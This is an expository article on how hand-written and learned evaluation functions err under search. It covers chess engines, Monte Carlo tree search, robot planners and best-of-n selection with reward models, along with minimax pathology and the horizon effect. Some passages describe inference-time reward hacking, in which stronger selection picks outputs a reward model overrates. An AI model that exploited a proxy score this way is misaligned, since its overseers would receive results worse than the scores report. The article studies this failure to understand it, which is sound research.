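# Hand-written and learned evaluation functions under search: where errors enter and when search makes them worse

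## What do search and evaluation each do in a planning agent?

A planning agent is a computer program that decides what to do by comparing possible futures. Its search procedure generates the futures, which may be lines of chess moves, sequences of motor commands for a robot, or complete draft answers to a question. Its evaluation function gives each one a numerical score for how good it is, and the agent acts on the one with the best score. Chess engines and Go programs work this way, as do many robot controllers and some systems that use language models.

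For decades people wrote evaluation functions by hand. Many of today's strongest agents use learned ones, usually neural networks trained on data. Both kinds are sometimes wrong, and an agent that picks the option with the highest score will do so whether or not the score is correct. The question is whether strong search makes the errors of a learned evaluation more harmful than those of a hand-written one. The answer is not obvious, because looking further ahead can show that a promising line fails, but it can also find the one state among millions that the evaluation overrates most.

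### Why an agent needs both parts

If either search or evaluation were perfect, the other would be nearly redundant. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, illustrates this with Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. The winning rule uses the pile sizes written in binary and lined up in columns. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A program that evaluates positions with this rule has to look only one move ahead.

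Chess has no known rule of this sort. A program could in principle do without one by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves a side, which gives about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Real programs therefore stop early and estimate the value of each position where they stop.

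### Searching a game tree

In a game tree, the root is the current position, each branch is a legal move to a new position, and the leaves are the positions where the program stops searching. In the simplest design, the program evaluates only the leaves, then uses a rule called a backup to combine their values into a value for each move available now.

Minimax is the classic backup rule. It assumes that both sides play the best moves according to the evaluation, so White picks the highest value and Black the lowest. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine leaves. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first move and the root takes the value +1. That value comes from a single leaf, so if the evaluation overrated that leaf, the error passes directly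 to the root.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has searched White's first move and found its value to be +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it examines leads to −7. The program skips the two remaining replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 or worse, and White can get +1 from the first move. Alpha-beta prunes more when it examines good moves early. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of four half-moves (two by each side), plain minimax evaluates 810,000 leaves, while alpha-beta with ideal ordering evaluates only 1,799.

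Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly, a little at a time, and it averages values where minimax takes extremes. Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023), in *Beyond Games*, divide each pass through the tree into four phases:

1. Selection: the program walks down from the root, choosing a move at each position by a formula, until it reaches a leaf.
2. Expansion: it adds the positions that can follow the leaf.
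3. Evaluation: it estimates a value for what it has just reached.
4. Backpropagation: it works that estimate into the average of every move along the path, and raises the visit count of each by one.

Older programs made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put a neural network in place of the random play. Their program, AlphaZero, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) for the expected result. In the form that Kemmerling and colleagues give, the selection formula scores each move *a* as

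Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) the network's probability for it, N(a) its visit count, N the visit count of the position, and c a constant that sets how much the program explores.

In an example with c set to 1, move A has probability 0.7, six visits and an average value of 0.1, while move B has probability 0.3, three visits and an average value of 0.4. A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.625, so the next pass goes through B. If the network gives the new leaf a value of −0.8, B's average drops to 0.1 and its score to about 0.29, so the following pass goes through A. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Researchers usually state the search budget in visits per move.

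The two designs use their computation differently. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the alpha-beta engine it played, searched 70 million.

### Searching over plans and drafts

Each action of a robot arm is a set of continuous numbers, and a plan is a sequence of actions, so the planner can't list every option and samples instead. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study a standard way of doing this, the cross-entropy method. The planner draws 300 action sequences at random, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It fits a new distribution to those 30 and draws the next 300 from it. After 30 rounds it returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan.

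For example, suppose a robot has to slide a puck 6 units with one push. The planner tries pushes of strength 1, 3, 5 and 8 and predicts slides of 2, 4, 7 and 11 units. The pushes of 3 and 5 come closest, so the planner next samples a narrower range around 4. Many planners carry out only the start of the chosen plan, then search again from wherever the robot ends up. The predictions may come from a physics simulator or a world model, a learned function that predicts the state that follows an action.

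Best-of-n selection is simpler still, and it is common with language models. The system draws n complete answers to one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a Monte Carlo search for a high-scoring output. There is no tree, and the search budget is n. Suppose a model writes four drafts whose true quality on a ten-point scale is 6, 7, 5 and 3, and the evaluation scores them 6, 7, 5 and 9. The system would return the best draft if it drew only the first three, but it returns the worst when it draws all four.

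### From written rules to raw positions

Shannon's evaluation function is a hand-written example. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the same sum for the opponent. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. If White has a rook where Black has a knight (+2), but also two doubled pawns (−1) and ten fewer legal moves (−1), the score is zero, meaning the position is level. The half-points and tenths were Shannon's rough guesses.

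A hand-written evaluation is one whose features and form people chose, even if a computer tunes the weights. In 2016, Stockfish still added up hand-chosen features, such as king safety and pawn structure, using weights that its developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. People also picked every feature in a program called Meep, but it learned all its weights by self-play from a random start. It beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

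A learned evaluation comes from a model fitted to data, though the amount of hand design still varies. NeuroChess, an early example that Silver and colleagues describe, fed 175 hand-picked features into a neural network. AlphaZero's network takes in little more than the placement of the pieces over the last eight positions and a few facts that the rules require, such as castling rights. Modern Stockfish uses NNUE, a small network that takes little compute to update after each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks of up to 270 million parameters that play chess without any search. They learned from positions in 10 million human games, and Stockfish 16 supplied the values.

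An evaluation function can also fall between hand-written and learned. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write evaluation functions as Python code for a tree search to use. The code reads like a hand-written evaluation, although no person chose its features. Lehrach and colleagues could test the model's code for the rules of a game against recorded play, but they had no correct values to test the evaluation functions against, so they generated several and kept the one that won a tournament.

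An evaluation's place on this range affects the kind of mistakes it makes. A formula that overvalues bishops does so in every position with a bishop, and a strong player can find the fault by reading the formula. A deep network can represent far more, but Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this may also introduce spurious errors. No explicit rule contains those errors, and they may appear in one odd position but not in similar ones. The formula's faults are easier to find, but that does not make it more accurate, and Shannon thought that any chess principle probably has counter-examples.

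### Estimating an outcome or standing in for a goal

A second distinction, independent of the first and at least as important, is whether an evaluation predicts a result that is decided by something else. In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, so an evaluation is a value estimate, meaning a prediction of the game's result. During training, AlphaZero plays a game to the end, scores it as −1, 0 or +1, and adjusts its network to reduce the squared difference between that result and its earlier estimates. The program can overrate a position for a long time, but playing the position out against good opposition will expose the error.

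A reward model has no such check. It is a learned function that stands in for the goal itself. To train one, developers usually ask people which of two answers, or two clips of a robot, is better, then fit scores that make those choices likely. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point lead implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring item about 88% of the time. Once the system has returned its answer or the robot has finished its task, the reward model can supply one more score, but nothing in the agent's own loop can show that the score is wrong. Showing an error requires a separate measurement, such as fresh human judgements or a simulator with the true reward built in.

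Hand-written evaluations can also be proxies for a goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a test suite that checks only some of a program's requirements. An old chess engine and a language model with a reward model therefore differ both in how people made the evaluation and in whether real outcomes ever correct it. If the language model does worse, the cause may not be that its evaluation was learned.

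### Where errors enter

A bad decision can start in the written specification. Shannon listed an exposed king as a weakness but left it out of his printed formula, which he said was missing many terms. With a learned evaluation, the error can start in the training data or targets. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained reward models for two simulated robots on crowd-sourced comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking on only 73% of pairs for one robot and 64% for the other. The chess networks trained on Stockfish's values can inherit Stockfish's mistakes.

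Evaluation errors also arise in off-distribution states, meaning states unlike those in the training data. Training did not correct the network on these states, and a search that tries thousands of odd combinations will reach them often. For a simple class of reward models, Bakshi and Bose proved that search is safe with enough labels. The number their guarantee requires grows in proportion to how much more widely the planner's proposals vary than the labelled examples did.

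Errors can also enter through the predicted next states. If a world model predicts the wrong state, even a perfect evaluation function will score the wrong state. A world model written as code can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested a program for the rules of a small board game with one tiebreak rule missing. The missing rule decided 2.5% of randomly played games, so the program could pass every check on a sample of random play. But the rule decided about half of competently played games, and a tree search using the faulty program scored 0.404 per game against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 0.495 in an even match.

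Search adds errors through the moves it ignores. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't change the result of a search, but engines combine it with shortcuts that can. Null-move pruning assumes that passing would be worse than the best available move, which is false in zugzwang, where every move does damage. In Monte Carlo tree search, the network's move probabilities can also cause the search to ignore moves. With c at 1 and 800 visits to the position, an untried move with probability 0.001 scores less than 0.03, and the program will not try it while any other move scores higher.

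A depth-limited search can misjudge a position if it stops partway through an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a material count at that point puts White nine points ahead. Engines guard against this with a quiescence search, which plays out captures and checks before evaluating. The way the search backs up values also affects the error at the root. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest errors up to the root while averaging lets errors cancel, which assumes that the errors are not all in the same direction.

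The last step is to choose the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this step to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item. Even when scores are right on average, the top score in a large batch tends to be too high.

### What more search can do to an error

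More search can correct an error when looking further ahead replaces a bad score with better information. In the queen exchange, searching one more half-move reveals the recapture. More search can also leave an error unchanged. In Wahi's example, every output's score exceeds its true value by the same constant, so the ranking is still correct and best-of-n returns the same output as it would with perfect scores.

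Amplification occurs when a larger search budget leads the agent to choose an action with lower true quality. In the example above, going from three drafts to four lowered the true quality of the returned answer from 7 to 3. *Whether or Where?* (2026) stresses that a larger selection budget alone can cause such a drop, with no change to the model's weights.

The optimism gap, a different quantity, is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. With three drafts it was 7 − 7 = 0, and with four it was 9 − 3 = 6. The choice got worse as the gap grew there, but a gap can grow without making the choice worse. If ten answers are equally good and a separate coin flip adds a point to each score or takes one off, the top score will be a point too high in all but one case in 1,024, yet picking that answer does no harm. A widening gap is therefore a warning sign of amplification,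 but proving it requires measuring the true value at two or more budgets. Wahi adds that the gap changes whenever the score's units or zero point change, so gaps from unrelated benchmarks are not comparable.

The same evaluation function can improve choices at one search budget and worsen them at another. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Search can also amplify evaluation errors without lowering average performance. For example, a larger budget might raise a Go program's overall win rate but worsen its choices in one rare type of position.

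Returns can also drop under harder search for reasons other than the evaluation. Bakshi and Bose ran their planner on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and with a learned reward model the true return dropped from 468 to 356 as the search got harder. When they used the true reward instead, the return dropped even more, from 575 to 396. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and under harder search the robot usually fell over before the run ended, which the 20-step score missed. Without the second run, readers would have blamed the reward model for a drop caused by the depth limit.

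## How can search shrink or enlarge an evaluation error?

### Why the top-rated option is usually overrated

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the top score to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three projects are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten. Since the true value is 0, these figures are also the average optimism gap.

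The chosen option's gap (its estimate minus its true value) can't be negative on average. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its gap is at least as large. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so that option's gap averages zero. The argument holds for any error distribution that meets this condition and for any correlation between errors.

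Equal true values are the worst case, because no option is better than the others. When three projects are worth −1, 0 and +1, the average gap falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. When they are worth −2, 0 and +2, the gap is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures, which replaced the results of a faulty simulation that made the gap shrink much too fast.

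A planning agent usually faces options whose true values vary widely. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True values then account for half of the variance in the scores, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error. The highest of 10 scores averages 2.18, made up of a true value of 1.09 and an error of 1.09, which is the optimism gap. With 100 options, the highest score averages 3.55, and both parts grow to 1.77. The larger search widens the optimism gap by 63%, but it also raises the average true value of the chosen option by 63%.

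Larger errors of this kind weaken the benefit of search without reversing it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of each score, on average, reflects true value. The chosen option's true value then averages 0.49 with 10 options and 0.79 with 100, while the gap between its score and its true value grows from 4.4 to 7.1. An agent that reported its own scores would be extremely overconfident, but it would still gain from the extra options.

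Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with the analyst's prior belief. In the example with equal spreads, this halves every score, which removes the gap but doesn't change the choice because the scores stay in the same order. The remedy affects decisions only when some scores are more reliable than others. It also requires probability distributions that, as Ben-Haim points out, the analyst may have no way to obtain.

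### When more options make the choice worse

One change to the example makes search amplify the error. Suppose the evaluation gives 1% of options a score of 10 although they are worth 0, the average for all options, and scores the other 99% as before. The probability that a sample contains at least one of these overrated options is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%, for 10 options and 92% for 256. Ordinary scores almost never come near 10, so the agent picks an overrated option whenever the sample contains one.

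| Options | True value of choice, normal errors only | Chance that the sample contains a grossly overrated option | True value of choice, with 1% grossly overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 22% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 92% | 0.15 |

Up to about 25 options, the benefit of having more ordinary options to choose from outweighs the risk of picking an overrated one. Beyond that, the risk outweighs the benefit, and with 256 options the agent does little better than picking at random. If the overrated options are worth −2 instead of 0, the agent does much worse than random, and the average true value of its pick from 256 options is −1.7.

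If options with higher scores are truly better on average, all the way up the scale, a larger sample can't lower the expected quality of the choice, because it only shifts the top score upwards. In the example with normal errors, this condition holds because the average true value is half the score at every level. In the example with 1% of options overrated, it holds up to scores of about 4 or 5 and fails at 10. Random errors with heavy enough tails can also break the condition, even without a class of faulty options.

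Average accuracy gives little information about whether the condition holds. A developer who checked the second evaluation on 50 random options would have about a 60% chance of finding none that were grossly overrated, and would then have no reason to prefer the first evaluation.

So far the errors have been independent. Smith and Winkler also considered two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen option's average error is zero. But if only some of the options share an error, it can change how the options rank and draw the agent towards the ones that share it.

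### How the backup rule treats one bad leaf

In a tree search, the backup rule determines how much of a leaf's error reaches the root. Suppose the agent can choose among ten leaves that are all worth 0, and the evaluation wrongly scores one of them +1. Taking the maximum returns 1, while an even average returns 0.1. The AlphaZero paper argues for averaging on the basis of this dilution.

Monte Carlo tree search, however, doesn't average the leaves evenly. If the program uses the selection formula given earlier, with c = 1 and a probability of 0.1 for each leaf, and tries the overrated leaf last, the average after ten visits is 0.1. It then selects the overrated leaf every time, so after 100 visits that leaf has received 91 of them and the average has risen to 0.91, most of the way to the maximum.

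That calculation assumes that every return visit finds the same +1. In a real tree, later visits go beyond the leaf and evaluate new positions. If the error is confined to the leaf and the evaluation correctly scores those positions 0, the leaf's average drops to 1/2 after two visits and 1/10 after ten, and the search shifts to other moves. If the evaluation makes the same mistake throughout the subtree, the average stays at 1 no matter how many more visits the leaf receives.

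A false lead also slows the search. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes AlphaZero and similar algorithms as greedy, because they spend most of their search below the first high-reward position they reach. If that reward is misleading, recovery can take time that is double-exponential in the depth of the solution. For example, 2 to the power 2<sup>d</sup> exceeds 4 billion at a depth of five. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a tree that has 1,000 promising positions at depth 50, only one of which leads to the solution. A search that stays under the first one it finds will almost certainly be in the wrong place. The double-exponential time is a worst case and doesn't show how often ordinary problems come close to it.

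### What an opponent's replies filter out

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every other move, which removes many of the overestimates that would otherwise attract the agent. Suppose a move allows ten replies, all leading to positions worth 0. Minimax gives the move the lowest of the ten scores, so overrating one position has no effect, but underrating one makes the move look worse. If each leaf independently has a 1% chance of each kind of error, the move looks too bad about 10% of the time. It looks too good only if all ten leaves are overrated (probability 10<sup>−20</sup>). One level up, the agent picks the move with the highest score, which favours overrated moves over underrated ones.

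Alternating between the agent's and the opponent's choices limits both kinds of error. In a small example, the agent has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and all four leaves are worth 0 but are scored with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. When the opponent takes the minimum and the agent then takes the maximum, the root value is only 0.10 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66. If the agent makes both choices itself, as a robot planner does, the root value is the highest of the four scores and averages 1.03 too high. Best-of-n selection has no opponent either, so nothing offsets its tendency to select overrated answers.

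*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) explains why the spread of errors narrows. When the evaluation underrates the better of two moves, the other move's score is often higher and partly offsets the error. When the evaluation overrates the better move, the other move's score usually has no effect.

The filter is much weaker when only one reply refutes a move. If nine replies lead to positions that are good for the agent and the tenth wins for the opponent, overrating the position after the tenth reply hides the refutation. In the example, the chance of this is 1% rather than 10<sup>−20</sup>.

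Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, calculated how search changes the error rate in games where every position is a win or a loss and the player always has two moves. Suppose the evaluation mistakes wins for losses, and losses for wins, 10% of the time. If both moves win, a one-move search misjudges the position only if it gets both moves wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If only one wins, the error rate is 9%. If both lose, a mistake about either makes the position look won, and the error rate rises to 19%.

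Searching one level deeper can reverse that increase in error. If both moves lose and the opponent has two winning replies to each, a search two moves deep misjudges the position only 2% of the time. If the opponent has just one winning reply to each, it misjudges the position 17% of the time, which is worse than the evaluation's 10% error without search.

### Games in which deeper search decides worse

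In a game where every won position has exactly one winning move out of two, repeating that arithmetic gives errors that keep growing with search depth. A program that searches one move ahead finds the winning move 90% of the time, compared with 83% at a depth of three and 73% at a depth of five. This is minimax pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions until the search gets close enough to the end of the game to determine the result.

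Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered the effect in mathematical models around 1980, and Judea Pearl analysed it soon afterwards. Like the calculation above, Beal's model had a fixed chance of mistaking a win for a loss at any depth. Its assumptions were artificial, but Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then found pathology in a playable game that Pearl had invented to study search efficiency.

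In Pearl's game, deeper search still led to worse decisions when the game was long enough, even though the evaluation is sensible and becomes much more accurate near the end. The game starts with a board that has a random 1 or 0 on each square. One player cuts the board vertically into equal parts and keeps one, then the other player cuts that part horizontally and does the same. When a single square remains, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1. The evaluation counts the squares that favour a player.

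Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, measured how often a program could tell a winning move from a losing one, using 3,200 simulated games for each setting. With seven moves left and five parts per cut, the program was right 59.4% of the time at a depth of one but only 53.8% at a depth of five, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At a depth of six it was always right, because the count identifies the winner when one move remains. With two parts per cut, deeper search raised accuracy from 76.2% at a depth of one to 81.1% at a depth of five.

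Nau repeated the test on a second game with the same moves and evaluation but a different way of filling the board. Each move in the game tree received a random value of +1 or −1, and a square counted as a 1 if the values on the path to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring squares shared most of their path, so they tended to have similar values. With five parts per cut, accuracy now rose from 96.9% at depth one to 99.8% at depth five. Since only the arrangement of wins and losses had changed, the comparison is good evidence that similarity between nearby positions protects accuracy as the search deepens.

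Nau also proved that, under certain conditions on the evaluation's errors and with enough moves in every position, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all moves receive the same top score. The program then has to choose at random. Pearl showed that in one class of games, the evaluation error has to fall by more than half with each additional level of search to avoid pathology.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought the earlier explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). Their simulations linked pathology to three conditions: many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation with only a few distinct values. More moves give the search more chances to meet an error. Similarity helps because a position with one good reply then tends to have several, so one misjudged leaf matters less. Coarse scores do harm because, as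 Luštrek explains, minimax discards the highest and lowest values as it goes up the tree. If the evaluation has only a few values, there may be just two left after several levels, as in Beal's model.

Nau and colleagues also found situations in real games where looking further ahead made decisions worse. These occurred in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. Luštrek found the same in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, where the effect was common but not very strong. Part of the cause was unrelated to evaluation errors. The algorithm searched again only after taking as many steps as it had looked ahead, so a shallow search had more chances to revise its route.

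### Monte Carlo tree search can fail even with perfect scores

Averaging does not rule out pathology. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied UCT, an older and widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses average values and visit counts, but not a network's move probabilities, to choose where to search. They generated games in which every position is a win or a loss. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability they called the critical rate, which they varied between games.

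They proved that at a critical rate of 1, UCT can get worse with more search even if its evaluation is perfect. In the proof, the program explores so evenly that it searches every move to the same depth. In a game with two moves per position, all positions one half-move below the winning move are won for the program, compared with half of those below the losing move. Five half-moves below, the figures are 69% and 66%. The program averages over these positions as if either player might play any move, so the difference between the two moves shrinks as the tree grows. Minimax with perfect scores would never make this mistake.

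The proof assumes an unrealistic amount of exploration. For a tree of 100 nodes, the exploration constant would have to be about 330, while practical values are often near 1. But Nguyen and Ramanujan often found pathology at much lower values in their experiments. They ran 500 games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 passes through the tree. To imitate a real evaluation, they drew scores at random from those that the chess engine Stockfish 13 gives to won and lost positions without searching. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually reduced accuracy at every setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning was also vulnerable to pathology, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

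Using deep Stockfish searches in place of perfect play, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled were unforgiving, with critical rates above 0.9. But in their artificial games they drew each position's score independently, so an error in one position had no bearing on the next. In chess, errors persist from move to move because the same pieces stay on the board. The experiments therefore show that pathology is possible in Monte Carlo tree search, but they don't show that it occurs in chess or Go programs.

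### Why chess programs still gain from depth

Chess programs had been playing better with deeper search all along. Kaindl (1988), in *Minimaxing*, cites a tournament between versions of the program Belle that used the same evaluation function and differed only in search depth. The version that searched three half-moves ahead had a rating of 1091, and the one that searched eight ahead had 2320, a gain of about 250 Elo points per extra half-move on average.

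Kaindl's explanation starts from the fact that a full search spends most of its time on terrible moves. In many of the leaf positions, one side has lost a queen for nothing, so even a rough material count identifies the winner. The true values of neighbouring positions also tend to agree. Beal checked this in the king and pawn against king ending, where a complete database gives the correct result for every position, and found enough agreement for deeper search to help.

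Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, showed that agreement between neighbours may not be needed to avoid the pathology. In their model, true values are real numbers and the evaluation adds random noise of the same size at every depth. Positions near a balanced root are themselves nearly balanced, so a little noise can make a win look like a loss. Further down, many positions are clearly won or lost, and the same noise rarely changes which side appears to be winning. This fall in the error rate with depth, which Beal's fixed error rate had left out, was enough to remove the pathology in their model.

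When a game can end early, some leaves of a search may also be final positions, which can be scored without error. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that a pathological tree becomes normal if enough of its positions, scattered at all depths, are final. This probably explains little about chess, since Kaindl cites statistics from the chess program Merlin in which checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search.

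Deeper search can improve chess play even when the evaluation contains no information. The Chess Programming Wiki describes work by Beal and Martin Smith in which programs gave leaf positions random scores and still played better when they searched deeper. The selection effect is a likely reason. The highest of ten random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, so the search tends to select positions where the program has more moves, and having more moves is usually an advantage in chess.

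Search may still enlarge errors in ordinary games. Pearl thought that it always does and that other benefits of depth hide the added errors. Kaindl disagreed and argued that pathology comes from unrealistic assumptions, but the endgame results of Nau and colleagues count against the stronger form of that claim. Wilson and colleagues, who are closer to Pearl, argue that every game both sides can win contains positions where all moves lose, and that one more level of search can raise the error rate in those positions.

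Wilson and colleagues' algorithm tracks the estimated chance of error at each position and keeps the unsearched score where deeper search would be less reliable. It avoided pathology in Pearl's game. It assumes that errors are independent, but they acknowledge that an evaluation that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow. They also found no way to combine the algorithm with alpha-beta pruning, so in a normal game it would search less deeply than an ordinary program.

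### What could differ between hand-written and learned evaluations

These calculations apply to both hand-written and learned evaluations. The evaluation in Pearl's game is a hand-written count of squares, and deeper search made its decisions worse. The results depend on how large the errors usually are, how often very large ones occur, and how far an error in one position carries over to others. Hand-written and learned evaluations may differ in all three.

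Search gains more from a learned evaluation if its typical errors are smaller. In the example with 100 options and normal errors, cutting the standard deviation of the errors from 3 to 1 raises the true value of the choice from 0.79 to 1.77. That advantage can disappear if the learned evaluation makes rare, gross errors. A hand-written formula can make gross errors too. Shannon's would score a position as level when material is equal and one side is about to be checkmated, but that error is common and easy to correct by looking a move or two further. AlphaZero's scores range from −1 to +1, which limits the size of its errors, though scoring a lost position as won is already the worst possible error in a game. Many reward models have no such limit on their scores.

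How many positions share an error may matter most. Suppose a formula overvalues bishops. If every line of play keeps them, the error cancels out. If some lines trade them off, the program will avoid those trades at any depth, because the error is still there at the leaves. A network can have equally persistent errors if it misjudges a whole type of position. It can also have isolated errors that vanish a move later, which a tree search should correct quickly. Best-of-n selection doesn't search beyond the finished answer, so an isolated error is as dangerous as a persistent one.

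The frequency of gross errors may also change with the search budget. It was fixed at 1% in the earlier example, but a larger search reaches more states unlike those the network was trained on, and the network may make gross errors more often there. A hand-written formula applies the same few terms in every state, so its rate of gross errors may change less.

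## Where do hand-written evaluations go wrong under deep search?

### What the strongest formulas contained

By the 1990s, hand-written chess evaluations had far more terms than Shannon's. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second on 480 special-purpose chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the win partly to its complex evaluation function. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, explains that each chip split the evaluation into two parts. The fast part took one clock cycle and covered the largest terms, such as where each piece stood, along with stored tables for simple endings such as rook against pawn. The slow part then scanned the board one column at a time, taking 11 cycles in total. The chip skipped the slow part if the fast score was already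 too high or too low to affect the search.

With enough terms, a formula could produce moves that looked human. In the second game of the match, Deep Blue improved the placement of its pieces instead of winning a pawn. Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened, but later withdrew the accusation. Klein (2022) notes in *Neural Networks for Chess* that even ordinary engines released in 1997 could find the move.

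Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces the middlegame formula from Stockfish's hand-written classical evaluation, which a neural network later replaced. The formula adds eleven terms: material, bonuses for certain pieces on certain squares, combinations of pieces, pawn structure, the quality of individual pieces, mobility, threats, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop), space, king safety, and a final adjustment for how winnable the position looks. Stockfish also had an endgame formula and blended the two scores according to how much material was left.

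To see how the terms combine, suppose each side has a rook, a bishop and a knight, and White has five pawns to Black's four. The values below, in pawns, are round numbers for illustration, not Stockfish's own.

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White is a pawn ahead | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| White has a passed pawn | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Black's rook has an open file | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| White's king is exposed | −1.0 | 0 |
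| Total | −0.1 | +2.0 |

If the program counts this position as one-third middlegame and two-thirds endgame, the score is +1.3. If the players trade rooks, the rook term disappears and the endgame share rises to perhaps five-sixths, which raises the score to about +1.9. A program playing White will therefore try to trade rooks, which usually helps the side with an extra pawn. But if the trade lets Black's king settle safely in front of the passed pawn, the game may be a draw even though the terms in the table still add up to +1.9.

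### Pushing a loss past the horizon

The best-known failure of these programs is the horizon effect, which Berliner (1973) named in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. It comes from combining a formula with a depth limit. The search detects a loss only if the loss happens before the search stops, so a move that merely delays the loss can look like one that prevents it.

The standard example comes from Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are about to trap. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black pushes a pawn to c4 and wins the bishop on the next move. A program that searches three half-moves and then plays out captures will find this, but it will also find that White can first push a pawn to e5, attacking a knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three half-moves are over. No capture now wins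 the bishop, so the program scores the line as the loss of one pawn instead of a bishop.

On White's next turn the threat is back. The program now gives up a rook for a bishop, which gains one more move. The two diversions lose 1 + 2 = 3 points, the value of the bishop, and White still loses the bishop. Berliner had watched programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

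Quiescence search, the usual remedy, is already part of this example, but it fails because it plays out only captures and the threat to the bishop starts with a quiet pawn move. Richard Greenblatt's program, the leading chess program of the late 1960s, also searched each new best line two half-moves deeper. This extra search exposes the sacrifice on e5 but misses any threat that takes two or more moves to carry out. Adding every quiet threat to the quiescence search would make it almost as wide as the main search.

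Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program overrates a gain. In one position, White wants a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once with a pawn. A five-half-move search finds that if White first trades pawns and then rooks, the knight reaches e5 on the last half-move. The formula adds its bonus for a well-placed knight, so White makes a committing trade for an advantage that lasts one move. Berliner concluded that a program has to check the stability of every term in its evaluation, not just the material count.

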